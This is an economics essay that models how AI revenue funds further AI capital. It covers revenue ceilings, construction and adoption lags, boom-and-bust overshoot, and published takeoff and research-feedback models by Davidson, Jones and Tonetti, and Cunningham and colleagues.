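AI revenue has a limit. In the revenue equation, AI sellers can earn at most c × W, the share of the wage bill they would capture if AI did all paid work. With a wage bill of $50 trillion and a capture share of a tenth, that is $5 trillion a year. One way to build in such a limit is to let each extra dollar of capital earn less as the stock grows:

R = rK(1 − K/Kmax)

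Here Kmax is the stock at which AI work would be so plentiful that it earned nothing. Revenue peaks at half of Kmax, where it equals rKmax/4, so a $5 trillion limit with r = 1 means that Kmax is $20 trillion. Putting this revenue into the rule gives

K′ = gK(1 − K/K*)

with g = sr − δ and K* = Kmax × (1 − δ/(sr)). This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that outgrow their food supply, and its solution is an exact S-curve. Capital starts out growing at 0.35 a year, as in the simplest case, and stops at K*, about $11.7 trillion, where all the reinvested revenue goes on replacing worn-out chips. The time it takes to get from a fraction p of this ceiling to a fraction q is

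T = ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))] / g

From 1% of the ceiling, capital takes ln(99)/0.35, or 13.1 years, to reach half. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/0.35, or 12.6 years.

| Year | AI capital | AI revenue a year | AI spending a year | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.12 trillion | $0.12 trillion | $0.07 trillion | 0.35 |
| 5 | $0.64 trillion | $0.62 trillion | $0.37 trillion | 0.33 |
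| 10 | $2.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.26 |
| 13.1 | $5.8 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 0.18 |
| 20 | $10.7 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion | 0.03 |

Capital grows only a hundredfold along this whole curve, so chips alone can't close a ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute. Most of the growth has to come from efficiency. If efficiency grows at 0.7 a year and competition makes firms pass every gain on to customers as lower prices, revenue per dollar of capital stays the same, and so do the figures in the table. The industry still closes the gap in about nine years, well before its spending levels off.

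If sellers keep some of the gains, the money also arrives sooner. All the times in the formula are inversely proportional to the early growth rate, so raising it from 0.35 to 0.7 would cut 13.1 years to 6.6. Efficiency gains that sellers keep have a larger effect than this one-time increase, because they raise revenue per dollar every year. In the table, revenue reaches half of its $5 trillion limit in year 10. When the equations are solved step by step, it gets there in about three years if sellers keep half of the efficiency gains, and in about two if they keep all of them. These figures assume that new chips start earning as soon as firms pay for them, which lead times rule out. Even so, the range suggests that the timing depends more on how much of the gains competition takes away than on the exact reinvestment share.

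### Tasks that still need people

The logistic curve assumes that the wage bill is fixed and that AI sellers gradually capture it. But as AI makes some work very cheap, customers may spend less on that work in total and more on work that still needs a person.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". A firm with unlimited software, for example, still can't build a house without somebody to install the wiring. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms shift towards tasks that become cheaper. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, in line with studies of how well machines replace labour.

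Their formula gives the gain in output if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks accounted for a share x of all costs at the start, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% even if σ were 0.5. Thinking work might be a third of output, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure for work AI hasn't yet done.

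The same mechanism reduces AI revenue. When σ is 0.3 and the price of tasks that make up a third of spending falls by half, their share of spending falls to about 24%. If the price falls by 90%, their share falls to 9%. AI sellers would do more work but collect a smaller share of what customers spend. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in the history of computers. The share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

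Machines have kept their income by taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated nothing more after 1950 while their existing machines went on improving, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. Late in the S-curve, AI revenue therefore depends on AI taking over more tasks, and improvement at the tasks it already does may bring in less money each year. If some tasks always need a person, AI revenue could peak and decline, and would then be too low to maintain the equipment it pays for.

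One weakness of the historical estimates is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The figures for computer income come from official statistics, so they don't have this problem.

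AI may also behave differently from earlier machines. 80,000 Hours expects the bottlenecks to mostly disappear if AI and robots can together do every step of production, including making more chips and robots. Until then, it allows for a phase in which physical work holds AI back and an additional chip earns less than it cost to make. A review of *GATE* published by Epoch AI makes the related criticism that the model fixes how well AI and people complement each other, whereas AI that now helps experienced workers might later manage or replace them. A low σ describes an economy well while people still have some tasks to do, but it stops mattering once they have none. The loop may therefore be weakest shortly before full automation.

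### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling firms have reached. At 5% of the ceiling, capital grows at 0.33 a year instead of 0.35. If the ceiling were ten times higher, with the same starting point and early growth, revenue would be only 7% higher than in the table after five years and 47% higher after ten. Company revenue is much too erratic for a forecaster to tell the two cases apart in the first five years.

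Anthropic's accounts show how erratic revenue growth can be. Its revenue more than doubled between the first two quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion for the third quarter, from an updated filing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, written when only press estimates of the third quarter existed, discusses whether growth will stay exponential or whether demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation. A logistic curve drawn through the three quarters levels off at about $19.5 billion a quarter, which would support saturation. But the same curve implies revenue of about $60 million in the second quarter of 2025, when actual revenue was about $790 million.

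Supply may explain the slowdown better than demand. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the short-term purchases turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it has contracted for, and usually pays more for it. It would have little reason to do that if its customers were losing interest. Still, Anthropic had by then committed to $895.4 billion of compute without knowing where the curve levels off.

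Jones and Tonetti find the same problem over a much longer period. In simulations based on the whole business sector, they compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first and becomes very slow in the second, but the paths look the same for 75 years. When they assume instead that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth in the first economy takes off before 2060. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the revenue curve, such as which tasks AI could do and what customers would pay for them.

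Efficiency may also follow an S-curve. The Epoch AI review asks how much *GATE*'s conclusions would change if trends such as the regular doubling of software efficiency were "logistic curves masquerading as exponential". Under the reinvestment rule, they would change a lot. Halving the reinvestment share causes a delay of about a year when efficiency grows at 0.7 a year, and about seven years when it grows at 0.1.

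## What do delays do to the loop?

In the equations so far, a dollar of AI revenue buys equipment that starts earning immediately. In practice, a firm first has to wait for chips to be delivered, and it needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. If the chip makers have no spare capacity, one of them has to expand a factory or build a new one. The firm then trains a model, and customers have to decide to buy it and learn how to use it. The lead time (τ) covers all of these stages.

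Some stages overlap. A firm can order chips while builders are still working on the data centre, so the lead time is shorter than the sum of the stages. Adoption mostly comes at the end, because customers can't buy a model before it exists.

According to *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), the economist Jevons wrote about such delays in 1871, and Kydland and Prescott showed in 1982 that the time needed to build equipment can amplify changes in technology into business cycles.

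### Growth with a lag

Suppose new equipment starts work τ years after firms earned the money for it:

K′(t) = sR(t − τ) − δK(t)

K counts only the equipment already in use. In the simplest case each dollar of it earns r dollars a year, so R = rK. If capital grows at a steady rate g, revenue τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gτ). Substituting this and dividing by K gives

g + δ = sr × e^(−gτ)

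The left side is what firms must spend, per dollar of capital, to replace worn-out equipment and still grow at rate g. The right side is what their reinvested revenue provides. Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying different values of g. The table uses the worked year's values, sr = 0.6 and δ = 0.25.

| Lead time | Growth of AI capital | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
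|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 year | 0.23 | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 years | 0.17 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| 3 years | 0.14 | 4.9 | 16.2 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 6.6 | 21.9 |

Last year's revenue was about 80% of this year's, so with a one-year lag, reinvesting 60% of last year's revenue means spending only 48% of this year's. The lag can't make a growing loop shrink, because its effect fades as growth approaches zero. It slows fast loops the most. If sr were 1.65, capital would grow at 1.4 a year with no lag, 0.63 with a one-year lag and 0.44 with a two-year lag.

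Real projects open in phases, so some of the equipment starts earning early. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, models this by having actual investment gradually catch up with the money set aside for it. With this method, the loop here grows at a rate of 0.24 if the average delay is one year and 0.19 if it is two. The review concludes that delays of a few years would reduce growth after full automation by a constant factor.

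The lag works differently if revenue rises more slowly than effective compute, which is the case when the revenue elasticity, ε, is below 1. Capital then settles at a growth rate that depends only on ε and the growth of efficiency, so a constant lag doesn't change it. The lag instead acts like a cut in the reinvestment share, which it multiplies by e^(−gKτ), so firms have less capital at every date. Putting this factor into the earlier formula for a smaller share gives

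delay = gK × τ / gA = τ × ε / (1 − ε)

At an elasticity of 0.5, lengthening the lead time by a year eventually delays every threshold of effective compute, including full automation, by a year. At 0.75 the delay is three years, and at 0.25 it is four months.

This assumes that equipment keeps its value while it waits. In *An alternative formulation for a delayed logistic equation*, Arino, Wang and Wolkowicz (2006) studied animal populations in which some of the animals that would have added to growth die during the lag. If AI equipment similarly lost value at rate δ before it started work, the loop would grow at only 0.15 a year with a one-year lag and 0.07 with a two-year lag, and it would shrink with any lag above three and a half years. Firms can avoid most of this loss by buying chips last. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion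 for computing hardware, so firms can delay about two-thirds of the spending until the building is nearly ready.

### How long are the lead times?

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow as an AI company invests more in compute. A different step causes the delay at each scale of investment.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
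| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. Buying tens of thousands takes longer, and Meta waited six months for 10,000. A company that wants more than about 100,000 usually needs a new building. Upgrading a chip factory requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. The factory's owner then has to install them and get production running reliably. The chip maker TSMC expected to spend about three years building its factory in Arizona, and permits can add years.

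Epoch AI estimates from these figures that lead times lengthen by about a year for every tenfold rise in compute. That estimate depends heavily on the new factory. Lead times rise by 4.5 years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, or a little more than a year per step. Without the new factory, they rise by 2 to 2.5 years over three steps, or eight to ten months per step.

Lead times matter in Epoch AI's argument because it expects investors to fund compute in stages. Nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn, and a mistake at that scale would be ruinous, so Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Longer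 lead times delay the results that would justify each further expansion.

Under the reinvestment rule, firms also expand in steps, but they are waiting for money rather than evidence. A convincing test of a model's economic value would therefore shorten the investors' wait but not the firms'.

Epoch AI applied its estimate to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Lengthening lead times delay this to around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so simply adding one year to the first step and two to the second would give a delay of less than three years. The rest depends on how the delays accumulate, which the analysis explains only briefly.

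Epoch AI also lists reasons why the slowdown could be smaller. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before anyone deploys it. Builders sometimes work much faster than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Firms can apply for permits before raising the money, and a government programme could pay to speed things up. AI itself might eventually help with design and construction. Epoch AI thinks lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold rise "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is about a year. It remains confident about the direction. It also notes that the argument concerns a company's total stock of compute, and that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share.

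Lead times that lengthen as capital grows slow the loop more than a constant lag does. With an elasticity of 0.5 and efficiency growth of 0.7 a year, AI capital growth also settles at 0.7 a year if lead times stay constant. If the lead time rises by a year for every tenfold rise in capital, capital grows at only about 0.46 a year, and a ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute takes 7.9 years to close instead of 6.6. If the lead time rises by four months for every tenfold rise, closing the gap takes 7.1 years.

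### What firms have built since

Epoch AI tracks large American data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, at a cost of about $30 billion per site. That range includes the two to three years in the 2025 table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest sites go from empty land to first operation in under two years.

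These times probably understate τ. They are measured from when builders begin clearing the land, which leaves out planning and negotiation, and they end before customers have paid for anything. They are also somewhat approximate, because Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after builders finish the roof unless there is other evidence.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips to 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, in Tennessee, before the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028. If the larger sites open on time, the gap will have been an ordinary pause between big projects, but a further delay of a year or two would make the 2025 forecast of a slowdown look much more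 accurate.

One of those sites is Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana. The 2025 analysis projected its completion in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. Epoch AI later estimated that the first phase would start in January 2028, but gave no clear date for the whole site. A site that opens in phases starts earning well before it is complete, so its completion date overstates the delay before revenue begins.

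Another reason to doubt that data centres will keep lengthening the lag is that a company can build several at once. Ten one-gigawatt sites built together each take about as long as one built alone, provided there are enough builders, chips and power connections. Delays at chip factories are harder to avoid, because a shortage of chips delays every site.

Firms have also announced far more than they have built. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone has signed infrastructure deals worth over $1 trillion. According to The Decoder, the partnerships OpenAI announced in 2025 total over 30 gigawatts, while Anthropic reportedly plans at least ten, though much about OpenAI's deals remains unclear. At $30 billion a gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion. These announcements weaken the argument that investors will insist on seeing results before they commit to the next stage, but they don't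 refute the 2035 projection, which concerns compute in use. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

### Customers take time too

Even a finished data centre with a capable model earns nothing until customers use it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei guessed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one to two years. He was much less sure when trillions of dollars of revenue would follow. He said it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long.

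If revenue depends on the capital firms installed some time earlier, the adoption lag adds to the construction lag in the growth equation. If firms took two years to build and one year to find customers, τ would be three years and the loop would grow at 0.14 a year.

American survey data show adoption rising steadily from a low level. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Firms' plans were a fair guide in early 2025, when about 9% said they planned to use AI within six months and actual use by the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing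 goods or services" and began asking about any business function.

The share of firms using AI understates how many people use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the same Census figure with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Many workers evidently started using AI before their employers did. None of these surveys measures spending, and a firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a firm that has automated a department.

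Profits have come more slowly than use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, taken in May and June. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, the share scaling it across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year. The share of respondents who attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI stayed about the same, at 37%, compared with 39% the previous year, as IT Brief UK reported. About 80% said AI had made them more productive personally.

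AI sellers' revenue can grow while the profit figure stays flat, because customers pay for AI while they are still learning to use it. Anthropic's sales multiplied over the same period. But customers may not keep paying. About a fifth of respondents said AI's running costs had already limited their use of it, though most planned to increase their AI investment. If many customers stopped paying before AI raised their profits, revenue would fall after firms had already ordered chips to serve them.

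### When the orders arrive too late

Suppose firms have $100 billion of AI capital and customers' demand has been doubling every two years. Equipment takes two years to arrive, so firms order enough to have $200 billion by then. Demand instead levels off at what $120 billion of equipment can serve, so $80 billion of equipment is idle when the orders arrive. If firms then stop ordering, wear at 0.25 a year brings the stock down to $120 billion in about two more years. If they wait until that point to order again, the stock falls to about $73 billion before the new equipment arrives.

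Biologists have a standard equation for this kind of overshoot. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, traces it to the ecologist Hutchinson, who was thinking of water fleas in 1948. The size of a brood depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, and by the time they hatch other young may have eaten it. Applied to AI capital, the equation is

K′(t) = gK(t) × (1 − K(t − τ)/K*)

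K* is the ceiling and g is the early growth rate, as in the ordinary logistic equation. The only difference is that growth slows according to how close capital was to the ceiling τ years ago. When capital reaches the ceiling, its growth rate still depends on its lower level τ years earlier, so it keeps growing.

The path capital takes next depends on g multiplied by τ. If this product is below 1/e (about 0.37), capital rises smoothly to the ceiling. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), capital overshoots the ceiling and then settles in smaller and smaller swings. Above π/2, the swings never die out. In 2006, Ruan described it as an open question whether every path settles when the product is below π/2. Mathematicians have since proved that it does, as *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) recounts.

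| Early growth of AI capital | Overshoots if the lag exceeds | Never settles if the lag exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (the worked year) | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.79 (2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025) | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 1.19 (3.3-fold a year, the estimated growth of all AI chips) | 4 months | 1.3 years |

Most lead times for data centres are long enough to make capital overshoot its ceiling somewhat at any of these growth rates. In a numerical solution with a two-year lag, capital peaks about 7% above the ceiling at the slowest growth rate and at roughly twice the ceiling at the middle one. Near the π/2 threshold, a full cycle takes four times the lag, so a two-year lag would produce a boom and bust every eight years.

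The lag in the growth condition above differs from the one in the delayed logistic equation because it applies to the money firms reinvest. Firms spend what they earned τ years ago, which slows growth but also limits how far capital can overshoot its ceiling. In the logistic example from the previous section, AI revenue can't exceed $5 trillion a year. Firms reinvest 60% of it, or at most $3 trillion, which can maintain no more than $12 trillion of capital. The ceiling is about $11.7 trillion, so capital can never exceed it by more than 3%, however long the lag. Arino and colleagues find something similar when they put the delay in the growth term of their population model. A population that starts below its ceiling stays below it, and there are no lasting cycles.

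In Hutchinson's equation, the delay is in the term that slows growth. Firms keep expanding in proportion to their current size and learn too late that the market is full. This requires spending more than their revenue, so a large overshoot needs outside money. An overshoot could also come from fixed contracts, if a company promised years ago to buy capacity that its revenue no longer supports.

Amodei's account sounds more like Hutchinson's equation. He told Patel that building or reserving data centres takes a year or two, so a company has to decide in advance how much compute it will want. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if the company bought $1 trillion a year of compute for that date and revenue came in at $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save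 it from bankruptcy. Companies therefore order less than their most optimistic forecasts would justify, and sometimes order too little. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand.

He also thinks forecasting errors decide whether an AI company makes a profit. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a $50 billion profit. If customers wanted only half as much, revenue would be $75 billion and the company would lose $25 billion, but it would have more chips left for research. If they wanted more, the company would earn more but have fewer chips for research. A surprise in demand therefore changes both how much money the company has for the next round and how quickly its models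 improve.

How much firms overshoot depends on how quickly they can change their plans. Ruan also analyses an equation in which growth responds partly to the current size of the population and partly to its past size. If the current size has at least as much influence as the past size, the ceiling is stable however long the lag. For AI companies, responding to current conditions would mean cancelling orders, delaying later phases of a site or renting out unused chips as soon as demand weakened. Anthropic's ability to do that is limited, because most of its infrastructure obligations are reportedly fixed.

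Spending on AI could also feed back into demand. In a business-cycle model dating back to the economist Kalecki, investment depends on past income and also raises present income, so the lag between income and investment can cause lasting cycles. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) gives a version in which cycles begin once the lag passes 5.4 units of the model's time. AI investment would feed back in this way if it supported the incomes of AI's own customers, for example if chip makers and cloud companies spent their profits from the boom on AI services.

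The delayed logistic equation exaggerates the busts, because AI capital can't fall faster than equipment wears out. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, a paper about population models with implausibly low minimums, calculates that when the growth rate multiplied by the lag is 2.5, the population falls to about a thousandth of its ceiling. At a depreciation rate of 0.25 a year, AI capital would take about 28 years to shrink that far, even if the industry stopped buying chips.

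## Which published models come closest to the rule?

No well-known forecast of full automation appears to limit AI spending to a share of AI revenue, but some models contain part of the rule. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, spending grows faster once AI can do a certain amount of work. In two economic models from 2026, higher output or revenue pays for more research. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, also uses revenue, but only to judge how close AI is to automating programming.

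### Spending that speeds up after a trigger

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it. Cognitive work includes anything people could do remotely, plus the thinking part of physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding what to do next. His simulation needs a budget for each year. In simplified form, spending I follows

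I′ = g₁I while f is below f*

I′ = g₂I once f reaches f*, until I = κY

Here f is the fraction of cognitive work that AI could automate, f* is the trigger, g₂ is a faster growth rate than g₁, and κ is the largest share of world output Y that investors will spend on AI. Davidson sets the trigger at about 6%, when investors "wake up" to AI's value and spend much more on it.

The trigger resembles the reinvestment rule because spending responds to what AI can already do. But f* only determines when investors speed up, and no equation compares their spending with AI revenue. Suppose cognitive work earns half of a $50 trillion world wage bill. AI that did 6% of that work would replace $1.5 trillion of wages. If sellers captured a tenth of that, they would earn $150 billion a year and, with a reinvestment share of 0.6, spend $90 billion on AI. If competition cut the capture share to a hundredth,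 they would spend $9 billion. Investors in Davidson's model would behave the same way in both cases.

His definition of "could automate" also means the trigger can be met before the sales happen. A task counts once the changes AI needs to do it would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Organisations with other priorities will take longer, and AI sellers earn nothing from them in the meantime.

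There must also be enough chips to replace everyone doing the task, and Davidson expected that to be cheap. A chip that rented for $1 an hour did about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of a standard estimate for the human brain, so matching a brain would cost about $10 an hour. He acknowledged that heavy demand might raise chip prices, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. In either case, investors could recognize AI's potential well before customers started buying it.

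The spending cap matters late in the forecast, and it rises only as fast as the economy grows. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive work by AI raises output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stay fixed. If the cap were 1% of a $100 trillion economy, spending could not exceed $1 trillion a year, and the full fourfold rise in output would lift that limit to $4 trillion.

Davidson assumed that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of the time. In his central estimate, AI could automate 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040.

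The main criticism of the trigger is that its date depends on assumptions about much harder tasks. Davidson's code calculates the compute needed for easy tasks from the gap G between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. Automating 5% of cognitive work, which is close to the trigger, takes the requirement for 20% divided by G^(2.5/7). With his G of 10,000, that is 1/27 of the requirement for 20%.

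If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, G becomes ten million and automating 5% takes only 1/316 of the 20% requirement. The easy tasks now need about a twelfth as much compute as before, although the forecaster learned nothing about them. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, the trigger arrives about two and a half years earlier. A critic who reran the full model with this change got the same figure.

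If spending grew 0.5 a year faster after the trigger than before it, moving the trigger two and a half years earlier would make spending about 3.5 times higher until it reached the cap. The problem is easy to fix, and the critic did so by setting the requirements for easy tasks at constant fractions of the 20% requirement.

The trigger works in only one direction, which is harder to fix. AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then stall for lack of good training data on the others. Investors would probably pull back, but Davidson's equations don't include that response. Under the reinvestment rule, spending would level off with sales.

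This difference affects one of Davidson's conclusions. He argued that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a longer takeoff makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI that can do some of the work arrives earlier and speeds up the rest. His trigger contributes to this result because it also makes money arrive earlier. However, takeoff might be long because AI is expensive to fit into real workplaces. Customers would then buy less of it, and under the reinvestment rule a long takeoff could easily delay full automation.

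### Economic growth that pays for research

In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors replaced the trigger with a continuous loop in which better AI raises output and higher output pays for more research. A second loop runs between fields of research; for example, better software helps people design better chips. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which works against both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome this.

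The reinvestment rule gives a simple version of their condition. Suppose efficiency grows p times as fast as AI capital, because firms use part of that capital for research. AI revenue then grows at

ε(gK + gA) = ε(1 + p)gK

If revenue grows faster than capital, then each year firms have more to reinvest for every dollar of equipment they own, so growth speeds up. The condition is therefore

ε(1 + p) > 1

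When efficiency growth comes from outside the loop, growth can run away only if the revenue elasticity, ε, is above 1. If revenue also pays for research, the threshold is lower (0.5 if p is 1).

Cunningham and colleagues describe a general condition, from Davidson and colleagues, for growth to accelerate in any number of linked quantities. The links form a matrix, in which each entry is the percentage by which one quantity's growth speeds up when another quantity rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the links together amplify a rise, is greater than 1.

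For example, suppose a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up further improvements by 0.6%, a 1% rise in AI capital speeds them up by 0.4%, and ε is 0.5. Neither efficiency nor capital could sustain its own growth alone, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below 1. Together they have an eigenvalue of 1, since doubling both quantities doubles the yearly additions to both. Growth is then steady, and strengthening any of the links makes it accelerate.

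Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model speeds up until a quantity becomes infinite. Real growth would hit some limit first, so the result is best read as a sign of rapid acceleration. The result can hold even when some tasks still need people, if automation advances fast enough.

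The simulation assumes that software research is automated, so it can't predict when full automation will arrive. Its reinvestment loop is also weak for now, because economy-wide output responds very little to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.4 a year, it will rise about 67-fold over those three years, which implies an elasticity of output with respect to effective compute of about 0.002. The elasticities estimated for AI revenue in company accounts were between 0.5 and 1.

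Whether a loop accelerates depends on how strongly its funding responds to better AI, not on how much funding there is. So although a loop funded by AI revenue starts with far less money than one funded by the whole economy, it is currently much more likely to accelerate.

### When output means one company's revenue

The model by Cunningham and colleagues comes closest to the reinvestment rule, because its output, which pays for computing and data, can be a single AI company's revenue. They consider such a loop "self-evidently already occurring" and think it could speed up AI progress even if GDP barely changed.

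They leave this loop out of their numerical estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect economic loops to work more slowly. The estimate covers only AI's contribution to its own research. They multiply three numbers, and if the product is above 1, the acceleration of progress sustains itself.

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is how much capabilities rise with effective compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many tests of AI models, they have risen about 6.5 points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute. The third is how much one more ECI point raises research effort, which nobody has measured directly. For the product of the three numbers to exceed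 1, each point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For a rough value, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when the evidence for any gain was weak. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the product is about 0.56. They conclude that AI's contribution to its own research isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

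This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% a point. But it also cites an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

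Their fuller formula includes money. In the notation used here, and leaving out the part about data, it becomes

L + ε(1 + p) > 1

where L is the strength of AI's contribution to its own research, or 0.56 in their estimate. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If the other two-thirds of research effort is computing that grows with AI capital, and the return to research is 1, then p is about 0.67.

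| AI's effect on research productivity | L | Revenue elasticity needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.26 |

With either productivity gain, the required elasticity is below the range of 0.5 to 1 from company accounts. An AI company that paid for all its computing out of sales could therefore be accelerating already, even though the estimate that leaves out money implies that it isn't. How AI companies fund themselves affects both whether the loop sustains itself and how fast it runs.

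There are good reasons not to read this as a forecast. The revenue elasticities come from a period when products and customers' familiarity with AI were also improving, so they probably overstate the effect of compute. The formula also ignores wear on chips. It assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which is reasonable for one company but not for an industry whose chip supply grows at a limited rate. Elasticities can also fall as a market fills up, so an acceleration may be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

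They also doubt that revenue pays for research, because investors provide most of the money that AI labs spend. Their paper therefore suggests counting a lab's whole budget as its output, so the elasticity would measure how much more money a better model brings in from customers or investors. That fits the labs better but abandons the reinvestment rule, because the budget again depends on investors' expectations. The elasticity would also be hard to estimate, since nobody has good data on how a better model changes a lab's cost of raising money.

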